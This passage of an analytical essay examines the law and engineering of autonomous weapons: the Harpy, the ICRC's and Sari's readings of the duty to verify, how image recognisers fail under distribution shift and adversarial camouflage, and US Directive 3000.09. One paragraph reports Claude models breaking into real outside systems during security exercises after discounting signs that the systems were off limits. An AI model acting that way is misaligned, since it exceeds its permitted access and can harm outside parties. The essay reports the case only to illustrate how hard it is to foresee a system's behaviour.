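With the Harpy, people carry out the legal characterisation before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and describing them in the weapon's library. The weapon then gathers information by detecting emissions, assesses it by measuring how closely each emission matches the library, and individuates the target by selecting one emitter. Sari contrasts this with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise types of target from camera images. If an army let such a weapon search for its own targets, the weapon would identify them by learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant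 ones, and it would have to track its target between detection and impact. The software would then do more of the verification, and do it less directly.

### Whether a machine may do part of the verifying

Sari's argument that the law allows this division of work starts from the wording of Article 57:

1. The duty applies to the particular object under attack and not to a category. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not tell anyone whether the thing a sensor has just detected is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van.
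2. When a commander activates a weapon that selects its own targets, there is no particular object yet.
3. She therefore cannot complete the duty at activation.
4. Either all such weapons are unlawful, or the law lets a machine perform some of the duty.
5. The ICRC and most states do not hold that all such weapons are unlawful, so they should accept that a machine may perform some of it.

On this view, the law still binds people but does not dictate which instruments they use to comply, as long as the machine does its part well enough. Sari adds that if people could feasibly verify the target themselves, and do so more reliably than the machine, then other things being equal they must. But where the military disadvantage of a human check would far outweigh the added protection, he thinks a sufficiently capable system could perform all four parts.

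The ICRC takes the opposite view. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but it holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Because nobody intervenes after activation, they must make that judgement beforehand for every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its operation, and allow for every change they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under tight limits. In August 2026 it recommended that a treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to military objectives by nature.

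Legal scholars divide along similar lines. Sari expects most people to reject the conclusion that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot exercise the discretion the law requires, but he cites Lieblich and Benvenisti, who accept it. On the other side he cites McFarland, who finds no explicit rule that a person must carry out each step of targeting directly, and Marco Sassòli, who thinks planners may be far away in time and place if they set the weapon's parameters and make sure it has the information to apply them. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a set of hypothetical cases for UNIDIR, records that states also still differ over how the law applies, and deliberately gives no legal conclusions. Earlier UNIDIR research found that many of these differences long predate autonomous weapons.

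Sari's third step is the questionable one, because a commander can sometimes verify an object she has never singled out by verifying everything it could turn out to be. If she knows that every radar in a valley belongs to the enemy's air defences, she knows this about whichever one the Harpy finds, so her legal assessment doesn't depend on which one it attacks. The ICRC's demand that people assess all possible strikes makes sense in such a place, and it doesn't imply that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Sari could rightly reply that something may enter the valley after launch and that the duty to verify continues. The disagreement would then be about how quickly the commander's knowledge goes out of date, which depends on the valley.

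He also accuses the ICRC of inconsistency. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a shorter version of his argument, he points out that the ICRC itself objects to classifying objects as military objectives in advance, because attackers must keep validating their targets. But the charge is weaker than it looks, at least for the Harpy, because the ICRC makes a partial exception for military objectives by nature, the only targets it would allow autonomous weapons to attack.

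He is more convincing when he says that technical and legal tasks are hard to separate. Matching an emission to a library is a technical task, but it is also how the attacker determines whether the object is a lawful target. Another lawyer, Damian Copeland, has argued that some rules presuppose human thought, such as the rule that an attacker in doubt must presume an object to be civilian. Sari replies that a weapon implements that rule if it holds fire below a set level of confidence. This works for doubts that the software can measure. But if a Harpy's software reports a match with 99 per cent confidence, that figure covers only the emission's resemblance to one in its library and doesn't account for the chance that the emitter has a neutral owner.

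In practice, the two sides differ most over speed. Suppose an enemy radar transmits for 40 seconds at a time, and it takes a minute to send data to an operator and get an answer. Sari's reading could excuse the attacker from asking, since the radar would stop transmitting before the answer arrived. The ICRC says that choosing a fast weapon cannot itself justify skipping a precaution. If another feasible weapon would have let a person step in and reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use that one. This is the better rule where such an alternative exists, because otherwise an army could escape the duty by buying weapons too fast to supervise. Where none exists, the commander must choose between an unsupervised attack and no attack, and justify that choice.

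### A radar beside a new hospital

Suppose a developer finished a Harpy's matching software in 2015. In March 2026 a charity opens a hospital in a disused school, and in April the enemy parks an air-defence radar in the street outside. A commander launches the Harpy to search the district. The radar's signal is the same as it would be on an empty hill, so the software matches it and the Harpy dives.

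The attack satisfies the duty to verify, because the radar is a military objective even though it is next to a hospital. Proportionality is the harder requirement, because someone has to weigh the harm to the hospital against the value of the radar. The attack may still be lawful. If the radar is guiding missiles onto aircraft and the likely damage is a few broken windows, a commander could reasonably go ahead, but she might have to hold back if the nearest ward is five metres away. The ICRC allows her to judge the value of each radar as part of a wider attack on the enemy's air defences, which can increase that value, but she must still take the harm to patients into account.

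The developer could not have done this weighing in 2015, and better signal-matching code would not have helped, because a radio seeker cannot detect hospitals. The commander could have done it in April if she had known about the hospital, and could have drawn the search area to exclude that street. To satisfy the ICRC, she would need to know what stands beside every place in the district where a radar might transmit, because the Harpy may find radars she didn't know about.

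Sari locates the problem later. He argues that nobody can finish a proportionality assessment before the weapon has selected a target, since both the harm and the advantage depend on which target it is. The Lieber Institute article sets out three ways for an attacker to comply after that point, and all of them are awkward for the Harpy:

- **A person decides.** The weapon sends its data to an operator before it strikes. IAI advertises a communication range of 200 kilometres, but a radio seeker's data would show only that a radar is transmitting. The operator would need a camera or a current map to see the hospital.
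- **The weapon decides.** Sari notes wide agreement that current systems cannot make the value judgements that proportionality requires.
- **The weapon breaks off.** It abandons any attack that might harm civilians or civilian property. To do this it must be able to detect them, or carry a map of places to avoid. A map from 2015 would show a disused school.

Sari is more willing than the ICRC to let machines perform legal duties, but his reading also rules out launching this weapon. Under the ICRC's approach, the commander may not launch because she cannot vouch for every possible strike, whereas under Sari's the reason is that nobody will be able to assess the strike that happens. In both cases she needs current information about the district, which the software does not contain.

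The case gets harder if the hospital opens after launch. Suppose medics set up tents beside the radar three hours into the Harpy's flight. The commander's map was accurate when she used it but is now wrong. Even a carefully written targeting rule cannot prevent the strike, but a person who hears about the tents and can still recall the weapon could, as could a sensor that detects tents.

### One hour over a small area, or nine over a large one

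The same software can therefore leave people with very different amounts of control, depending on how long it runs and where. In a hypothetical example, a commander has checked every site where a radar might stand in an inhabited district and found no civilians nearby. At each site, there is a 2 per cent chance every hour that civilians will arrive and stay.

If the search covers one site, the chance that her check is out of date is 2 per cent if the Harpy strikes after an hour and about 17 per cent if it strikes after nine. The chance rises because her information is eight hours older, even though the weapon is the same.

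Suppose the area contains twelve possible sites. The Harpy will strike only one, so after nine hours the chance that civilians have moved in beside the site it strikes is still about 17 per cent. But the chance that they have moved in beside at least one of the twelve is about 89 per cent. The larger area makes the ICRC's test much harder to pass, because the commander has to vouch for every possible strike. Her first check is also harder, because she has twelve sites to examine and may never have seen some of them.

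The number of people living in an area can matter more than its size. In a desert where the hourly chance of civilians arriving at a site is 0.01 per cent, a nine-hour search over twelve sites leaves about a 1 per cent chance that civilians have arrived at any of them. That is lower than the 2 per cent chance for a single site in the inhabited district after one hour. The ICRC says that the risk of an outdated judgement grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and how changeable the situation is. It would restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians. It also wants users to be able to monitor and deactivate the weapon or, where they cannot, the weapon to have a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

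A commander can recover much of the lost control without changing the code. If she replaces the nine-hour search with nine one-hour flights and rechecks all twelve sites before each launch, the chance that civilians have moved in beside the radar the weapon hits falls back to 2 per cent. The chance that they have moved in beside at least one of the twelve falls from 89 per cent to about 22 per cent, which may still be too high for an inhabited district.

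## An image recogniser trained on examples: when nobody writes the targeting rule

People wrote the rules that the Phalanx, the Patriot and the Harpy use to pick out targets, and engineers can read those rules after an accident. It is much harder to write a rule for recognising a military truck in a camera image. The truck may be green, white with snow, or half hidden by a tree, and a small change of view alters nearly every pixel value. Developers therefore rarely try. Instead, they build an image recogniser by collecting examples and having a computer search for a rule that fits them.

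A recogniser becomes part of an autonomous weapon only if its output determines what the weapon strikes. The Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to Military Times in 2026 said they always leave the final strike decision to an operator. But the same software could guide an unsupervised loitering munition, and the rule that training produced would then be the weapon's target profile.

### How training produces a rule

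Before training starts, the developer chooses the data, the labels, the model and the measure of error. The data are the example images. The labels are the correct answers, such as "military truck" or "civilian truck", which people usually supply. The model is a formula that turns an image into a score for each possible answer, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. The measure of error sets a penalty for each answer based on how far it is from the label.

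Another program, the optimiser, then looks for the parameters that make the average penalty on the examples as small as possible:

θ* = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the n example images and yᵢ is its label. The model's output for that image, with parameters θ, is f_θ(xᵢ), and L is the penalty for that output when the label is yᵢ. The sum divided by n is the average penalty, and "argmin" means the value of θ that makes it smallest. In practice the optimiser finds parameters that give a low average penalty, but not necessarily the lowest.

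A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives "military" a probability of 90 per cent for a picture of an army truck, the penalty is about 0.11; at 10 per cent, it is about 2.3. For each small batch of images, the optimiser calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the average penalty, then adjusts them all slightly. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, trained a drone detector with about 21.2 million parameters in this way, using batches of 32 images and up to 300 passes through the training set. After training, a developer normally checks the model on images kept out of training and chooses the score above which an object counts as a target.

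The developer wrote the training procedure, but the targeting rule it produced consists of 21.2 million numbers. Nobody can tell by reading them whether the rule depends on a truck's outline or on the mud under its wheels. Schwarz writes in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that with such networks a person can specify the ideal outcome without controlling, or necessarily understanding, the path to it. McFarland's first step, that people define the process the software follows, is therefore true of the training but only loosely true of the targeting. One could argue that people adopt the rule when they approve the finished recogniser, much as a minister adopts a regulation her officials drafted, although the minister can read the regulation.

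### Frozen software and software that keeps learning

Most developers eventually stop training and freeze the parameters. From then on, every copy of the software gives the same answer for the same image, however many other images it has processed. If the software keeps learning, its parameters keep changing during use, so two copies that started out identical can come to classify the same truck differently.

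Much of the philosophical worry about "learning" weapons concerns the second kind, and McFarland wanted developers to restrict in advance what such weapons could learn. A frozen recogniser avoids part of that worry. The weapon flies with the same version that people tested, and investigators can run that version again on the recorded images after an accident. It is as much a pre-set algorithm as the spring in a landmine, although nobody chose its settings one by one. But the traffic, the weather and the enemy's behaviour can still change after the parameters are frozen.

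### One recogniser on two roads

Suppose a frozen recogniser flags 95 per cent of military trucks and 2 per cent of civilian ones. An army uses it on a supply road near the front, where half the trucks are military, and then on a market road, where almost none are.

| | Supply road | Market road |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 500 | 10 |
| Civilian trucks | 500 | 990 |
| Military trucks flagged | 475 | 9.5 |
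| Civilian trucks flagged | 10 | 19.8 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 98% | about 32% |

The code and its two error rates are the same on both roads. The developer set the parameters and the threshold, and the commander chose the road and the time, but which trucks were there depended on the surroundings. If a weapon attacked everything the recogniser flagged on the market road, about 20 of every 29 strikes would hit civilian trucks. Neither the developer nor the commander would have intended that, even though the software would have performed as well as it had in its trials.

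A developer can report that the recogniser flags 95 per cent of military trucks and 2 per cent of civilian ones, but cannot say what share of alerts will be right without knowing what share of the trucks are military. At these rates, about half the alerts are right when one truck in 50 is military, and fewer when military trucks are rarer. The recogniser would have to flag only 0.02 per cent of civilian trucks, a hundredth of its present rate, for 98 per cent of its alerts on the market road to be right. It would be far easier for the commander not to use the weapon on that road.

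### When the error rates change as well

The change of road is a mild form of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test the software and the data it processes in use. It is mild because only the mix of trucks changed. In more severe forms the images look different, and the 95 and 2 per cent figures no longer hold. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) list weather, surroundings and the appearance of the objects among the causes. They expect the problem to be especially serious in military work, where large, representative sets of images are expensive or impossible to get.

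Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental recogniser that the US Air Force discussed in 2021. Developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at an angle. On images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this kind of failure using images from synthetic aperture radar, which images the ground from radar echoes by day or night. The standard test set contains ten types of military vehicle, and modern recognisers name the type correctly in about 99 per cent of images. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a recogniser on what remained. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73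 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differed enough to identify it.

This shows that a recogniser could score well without using the vehicle in the image, but not that ordinary recognisers do so. Shaya's next experiment is better evidence that they do. It used a newer collection of images, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. Shaya trained a recogniser on images from the two simplest, sandstone and bare soil, and then tested it on the other three, a factory site, a town and woodland.

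| What the recogniser was given | Right in the training scenes | Right in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97% | 23% |
| Vehicle only | 95% | 31% |
| Background only | 76% | 7% |

Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by eight points, so the background had been misleading the recogniser that saw whole images. A larger model that other researchers had already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background slightly more than the ordinary model did, although their main scores were almost the same.

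Shaya also varied the angle at which the radar pointed down, keeping the amount of training data constant. Recognisers trained at a single angle were right 83 to 89 per cent of the time at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent at angles 15 degrees away from the nearest one in training, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

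The most worrying result for a weapon concerns gaps in the training set. Shaya trained the recogniser on images of 30 vehicle types at both a shallow and a steep angle, and of another ten at the shallow angle only. At the steep angle, it correctly named the 30 types 69 per cent of the time but the other ten only 9 per cent of the time, and it mislabelled those ten as one of the 30 in about nine cases out of ten. If none of the 40 types had appeared at the steep angle in training, it would have been right about 22 per cent of the time. The recogniser had apparently learned to associate the steep view itself with the 30 types. If an army trained a recogniser on pictures of enemy rocket launchers from above but of fire engines only from the side, it could mistake a fire engine seen from above for a rocket launcher.

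These figures don't predict how often a real weapon would hit the wrong vehicle. Choosing among 40 types is harder than telling a military truck from a civilian one, and Shaya used only 230 images of each type in the experiments on angle. But other tests suggest that the general problem is not limited to radar. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran one ready-made recogniser on military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time on the first, 45 on the second and 88 on the third. The videos differed in quality, and testing on only the first and third would have made the recogniser look much more reliable.

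Training on more varied images helps, as does training a model to ignore differences that don't matter, but Hofmeijer and colleagues caution that a new place may still be unlike anything in the training set. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the collection of 40 vehicles, reports finding no good method for dealing with changes of scene and angle. Developers can't easily use civilian data instead. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors trained on civilian images against 3,316 frames recorded at military sites in France and Norway. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of finding people and vehicles, and the study concluded that developers still need to train on military images.

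### Fog and disguise

Levy Birkental and colleagues tested how fog affects the drone detector described above. They added ten levels of artificial fog to videos of drones in clear skies, so that only visibility changed. They scored the detector from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more drones, raising fewer false alarms and placing its boxes more accurately.

| Fog | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
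|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Lightest | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Fourth level | 0.122 | 0.437 |
| Thickest | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Training on foggy images greatly improved detection in moderate fog and slightly worsened it in clear air, but detection still collapsed in the thickest fog. Without that training, the detector found 92 per cent of the drones in clear air and only 38 per cent at the third fog level. Levy Birkental and colleagues stress how much of the loss came with the lightest fog, but that loss was large partly because their lightest fog was already more than a third as dense as their thickest. The score fell most steeply just beyond the lightest fog, from 0.373 to 0.122 over about a fifth of the range of fog density. A tester who measured only clear air and the thickest fog, then drew a straight line between the two results, would have expected a score of about 0.26 at the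 fourth level, twice the true figure.

The fog was artificial, and thickest in the middle of the image, where most of the drones were. With uniform fog, the score still fell from 0.492 at the lightest level to 0.114 at the thickest. In a separate simulation reported in *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), snow raised the share of drones that detectors missed by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false detections hardly changed. For a weapon that attacks trucks, missing a target is safer than misidentifying a vehicle, as Shaya's recogniser did when it labelled an unfamiliar vehicle as a familiar type. Missing targets is the more serious failure for a weapon that defends a base against drones.

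Enemies can also deliberately change how things look. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied shore cameras that watch for uncrewed boats carrying explosives. A program designed printable patterns to confuse the recogniser, and Reifschneider added them to the boats' hulls in digital images. When the program could use the recogniser itself or a closely related one, the patterns hid 18 to 29 per cent of the boats that the recogniser had previously found. Against a recogniser of a different design, they hid only 5 to 8 per cent. In 420 attempts, no pattern made a hostile boat pass as a harmless one. Each rate came from a small sample of 33 to 37 images, and Reifschneider did not test the patterns on real boats.

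An attacker may not need such patterns. In Red Sea attacks, explosive boats have carried dummies or used the hulls of fishing boats. Reifschneider assumed, without testing it, that such a disguise would fool the camera. It could fool a human lookout too, so this weakness isn't unique to trained software.

Specially designed patterns can exploit what a detector has learned from its examples. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers dressed computer-generated people in camouflage. A detector scored 0.70 at finding the people when the patches of colour were arranged at random, but 0.26 when a program arranged patches of the same colours. Both versions look roughly like ordinary camouflage. No developer would have written a rule that depended on such a difference, and nobody would have discovered that dependence by reading the detector's parameters.

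### An objective that misses its purpose

In Shaya's scene experiment, the optimiser did very well at its objective, which was to find parameters with a low average penalty on labelled images. The purpose was to recognise vehicles, but the objective's formula has no term for vehicles. In the training scenes the background helped to predict the label, so a rule that used the background had a lower penalty. The difference between the objective and the purpose showed only when the scene changed.

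The developer can also choose a measure of error that doesn't suit the purpose. On the market road, software that labelled every truck civilian would be right 99 per cent of the time. The recogniser that finds 95 per cent of military trucks would be right only 98 per cent of the time, because of its 20 false alarms. If the developer trained on images in that proportion and counted only the number of wrong answers, the optimiser would favour the software that labels every truck civilian.

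Developers avoid this trap by giving some errors a larger penalty. Suppose the penalty for missing a military truck is 20 times the penalty for flagging a civilian one. For every thousand trucks, the software that never finds anything then totals 200, and the working recogniser about 30. If the larger penalty is for flagging a civilian truck instead, the totals are 10 and about 400, and it is better to flag nothing on that road. Setting the penalties partly means judging how many missed targets are as bad as one wrongly flagged civilian truck. This is one of the few parts of the targeting rule that a person writes, and the developer may settle it years before anyone knows which road the weapon will be used on.

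The measures used in testing can also fail to reflect how useful a detector would be. Liezenga and colleagues found that some of their detectors scored lower when the box they drew around a tank left out its gun barrel, although in combat it would matter far more that the detector had found the tank.

Much more capable software, outside weapons, can also pursue an objective further than its makers intended. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examines four cases in which its Claude language models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The exercises were meant to measure the models' skills without hurting anyone. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The models discounted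 signs that their surroundings were real, or that the real systems were off limits, and continued the task. When separate copies of the model in the most serious case were shown the same signs without the earlier history, they were much more likely to conclude that the surroundings were real. Anthropic found no single cause, but it noted that many training tasks take place in simulations, which may have biased the models towards concluding that they were in one. Its tests before release had not revealed the problem because none had combined mixed signs of reality with a task that had no permitted solution. An image recogniser doesn't reason about its situation, so these incidents can't be used to estimate how often one would misidentify a truck. They show that a developer with full access to a system and a large programme of tests can still fail to foresee what it will do in surroundings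 that the tests left out.

### What tests and narrow limits can do

People control many things without knowing how they work. The handler of a bomb-detection dog doesn't know what rule the dog follows to pick one suitcase out of a hundred. But the handler knows from trials how often the dog is right, and uses it only for the work it has trained for. The parents in the thermostat example didn't need to know how the thermostat worked either. If control depends on foreseeing what a device will do where people use it, then people can gain control by testing the device and restricting its use, as well as by reading its rule.

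This is a good reply to the view that an unreadable rule is automatically out of control, but its strength depends on what a test can establish. If testers show the truck recogniser 1,000 civilian trucks and it flags 20, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true false alarm rate is between about 1.3 and 3.1 per cent for similar trucks and conditions. At those rates, between 24 and 42 per cent of its alerts on the market road would be right. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.02 per cent, they would need to test about 15,000 civilian trucks without a false alarm.

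The condition "like those in the test" is the difficult part. For rule-based systems, engineers can often work out what the rules would do with each possible input. Alblas and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for an image recogniser. The number of possible grey images of just 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has more than 39,000 digits. Testers therefore have to sample, and even a sensible plan gets large. Four viewing angles, ten levels of fog and five kinds of scene, for each of 40 types of vehicle, make 8,000 combinations. At 100 images per combination, that is 800,000 images, about 240 times as many as Liezenga and colleagues had in their military set.

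The recogniser that performs best in one place may not be the best elsewhere. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared software that finds landmines on the surface, and the detectors ranked differently on new ground than on familiar ground. One fire engine labelled as a rocket launcher proves that the mistake can happen, but 1,000 tries without it don't prove that it can't, especially since testers mostly sample what they expect, while an enemy can search for the one pattern that fools the recogniser. Simulation can mislead even testers who imitate the enemy. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) found that patterns laid around a car hid it best from an overhead detector in digital images, but a pattern on the roof worked better when they printed the patterns and photographed real cars.

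Mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling, but only for narrow questions. One method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tries to certify that a small classifier's answer will stay the same under every distortion of a given kind and size. For images slanted slightly to one side, it certified 76 out of 100. With twice the permitted slant, it certified four. The other 96 may also have been safe, since the method may have run out of time. A proof about slanted images does not show how the classifier would handle snow.

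A recogniser's confidence score comes from the same training as its answer, and can be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions. Sari's response to legal doubt, that a weapon can hold fire below a set level of confidence, depends on that score being reliable. The Air Force's recogniser would have passed an 85 per cent threshold while being wrong three times out of four. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that estimates based on a radar detector's own confidence tend to overstate how well it performs after conditions change.

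Limits that people write are more dependable, because they don't rely on the recogniser's own score. Shaya suggests one for radar images. The angle from which an image was taken is always known, so the system can compare it with the angles in its training set and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. An unsupervised weapon would hold fire instead. Such limits work for conditions that somebody has thought of and that an instrument can measure, such as angle, time of day or visibility. A limit for "ground unlike any in the training set" is much harder to write.

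A second sensor can provide another limit. To detect disguised boats, Reifschneider compared the camera's label with the boat's movement on radar. If the camera labels a boat recreational but it is heading towards the port faster than such boats normally do, the system raises an alarm. In simulated attacks at 15 to 20 knots that came straight in from less than four nautical miles away, this check caught 94 to 95 per cent of the boats. Together with a second check on speed alone, it flagged about one in eight innocent recreational boats. That might be tolerable for an alarm that sends a patrol boat to look, but not for a weapon. Reifschneider accordingly presents the work as a way to compare defences, not as approval to field one.

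A second check could do more on the market road, where the recogniser flags 9.5 military trucks and 19.8 civilian ones. Suppose a different sensor confirms 90 per cent of the military trucks and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the civilian ones. If the two sensors make their mistakes independently, about 8.6 military trucks and one civilian truck remain flagged, and the share of correct alerts rises from 32 to about 90 per cent. The gain may be much smaller if both sensors are cameras that fail in the same mist.

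In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey makes a related argument for keeping uses narrow. He says that in a restricted task people still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like, and can check the software's work. This supports using recognisers to advise people more than it supports a weapon that strikes before anyone sees the result, because then the checking has to happen before launch. The certificate Cummings proposed would have to state the angles, weather, scenes and types of vehicle for which the test results hold, and the commander would have to know whether the conditions on the day matched them.

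A commander can sometimes foresee the result well without being able to read any of the recogniser's parameters. Suppose military police have closed the supply road to civilians, the sky is clear, and the weapon will look down at an angle that testers covered thoroughly. The 2 per cent false-alarm rate then hardly matters, since there are no civilian trucks to flag. But if families fleeing the fighting start using the road an hour after launch, the recogniser will flag about one in 50 of their trucks, and perhaps many more if the trucks are piled with furniture and the training set had no trucks like that.

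## United States policy: programmed targeting decisions and the limits a developer may set

An army that fields an image recogniser must decide who tests it, who chooses which road it may watch, and who must notice when refugees start using that road. The United States has had written rules on these matters since 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

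### What the directive asks of people

Most of the directive consists of duties for people other than programmers. They cover each of the four questions that apply to any weapon or incident:

| Question | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| What did the developer fix? | Testers must check that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. |
| What did the commander set? | The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. |
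| What was left to the surroundings? | Officials must watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. |
| Did the result match what anyone intended? | Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels. |

Operators must also have an interface they can readily understand, with clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Such feedback might have helped the officer who, in April 2003, ordered Patriot launchers to ready status without realising or remembering that the batteries were in automatic mode. The armed services must certify that operators have learned what the weapon can do, and commanders must use it in a way that fits its design, testing and approval.

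Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment later change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. An army approved to use a truck recogniser on a closed supply road could not assume that the approval covered a busy market road, even if no parameters had changed.

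The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators" did not intend as targets. The definition does not mention the developer's intent. The directive also defines failure broadly, listing "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes. The Patriot's software followed its developers' criteria when it labelled a British Tornado a missile, so in McFarland's terms it did not malfunction. Under the directive, shooting down the Tornado would still count as an unintended engagement. American policy therefore does not treat a weapon as sufficiently under human direction just because people wrote its rules.

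A weapon's category can depend on how people use it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If a crew sees a column of tanks and fires a homing missile that picks out one of them, the crew has selected a specific group, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous. If the crew fires the same missile into a valley because there may be tanks there, it has chosen only a type of target, which the directive says is not enough. By this test, a Harpy sent to find any hostile radar is an autonomous weapon.

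Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points to a weakness in this arrangement. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. Commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but this safeguard is an administrative rule that someone can lift without changing the software.

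The senior review does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The Phalanx qualifies, and so, on a plain reading, does a Patriot battery guarding against missiles. These weapons must still pass testing and legal review, but the Patriot shows that a defensive weapon can need as much scrutiny as an offensive one. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Mines fall outside the directive altogether.

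### Programmed "decisions"

The fullest official explanation of this policy is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE in Geneva. According to the paper, the directive reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" related to targeting. In the American view, a shell or missile that selects its own target takes no decision away from people, because its programming and sensors carry out the intentions of the forces that fired it. One of the paper's examples is the SMArt 155, the sensor-fused shell that could mistake a school bus for a tank.

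So far this is close to McFarland's argument. But the United States does not expect the program to apply the law. The machine need not assess whether a target is a military objective, because people can arrange its use so that a simple rule is enough. The paper describes two ways to do this:

- **A boundary.** The weapon operates only inside an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. Using it there is like shelling the complex with artillery.
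- **A signature.** The weapon responds only to something specific to military objects, such as radio frequencies that civilian objects generally don't emit. Many states already have weapons that home in on enemy radars in this way.

In both cases the commander makes the legal judgements, including those on distinction and proportionality, and remains accountable for the attack. The developer supplies a reliable boundary or a sensor that recognises the right signal. Neither the boundary nor the sensor can show whether an ambulance has just driven into the headquarters complex, or whether a charity has opened a hospital beside the radar. The American position therefore depends on commanders knowing this, but the paper sets no standard for how much they must know or how recent their information must be.

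### Why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control"

American officials have long resisted "human control" as a standard, and the working paper gives several reasons. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement if he only presses a button whenever the computer recommends a strike. Conversely, taking control away from people can serve their intentions better. A US Air Force system, for example, takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, pulls it clear, and returns control to the pilot. Automation can also relieve operators of routine tasks, leaving them more time to understand what is going on.

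The United States further argues that control is only a means, because the law of war requires distinction, proportionality and precautions, and none of its treaties was written to increase human control for its own sake. It adds that weapons differ so much in how people control them that a lesson from one may not apply to another, and that technical progress could soon make any detailed standard obsolete. The word "appropriate" is therefore deliberately flexible. The United States thinks less human involvement may be more appropriate with the Phalanx, because the gun can hit an incoming missile much faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

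This disagreement is partly about words. Roff and Moyes, like the United States, describe a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them to. Both consider this arrangement inadequate, but Roff and Moyes say the person lacks meaningful control, while the United States says the person has control but lacks judgement.

Judgement and control also differ in substance, because a commander exercises judgement at particular moments, whereas control has to last for as long as the weapon is running. She may judge an attack well at noon but be unable to stop it at three o'clock, after medics have put up tents beside the target. American policy partly allows for this. The working paper counts an attack on an authorised target as unintended if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation, for instance through a ceasefire. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or seek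 further input when it cannot finish in time, which is a requirement for control even if officials use another term.

The paper is less convincing on the Patriot. It concludes from studies of the friendly shootdowns that failures often result from operator error, and that better training and adherence to procedures could prevent them. Training was part of the problem in 2003, but so were the Patriot's overly broad classification criteria. If officials treat such accidents mainly as operators' mistakes, they may leave the faulty criteria in place.

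### DiNapoli's case for "meaningful human control"

DiNapoli thinks the United States is rejecting a standard that it already meets in practice. He notes that the working paper repeatedly uses the term "manual control", and he finds this reading too narrow. He argues that a state can ensure that machines carry out human intentions only by controlling them. He proposes that control of a system is generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape its outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and the less they do in one role, the more they must do in another. He does not require that someone always be able to intervene, because states already use weapons that don't always allow it.

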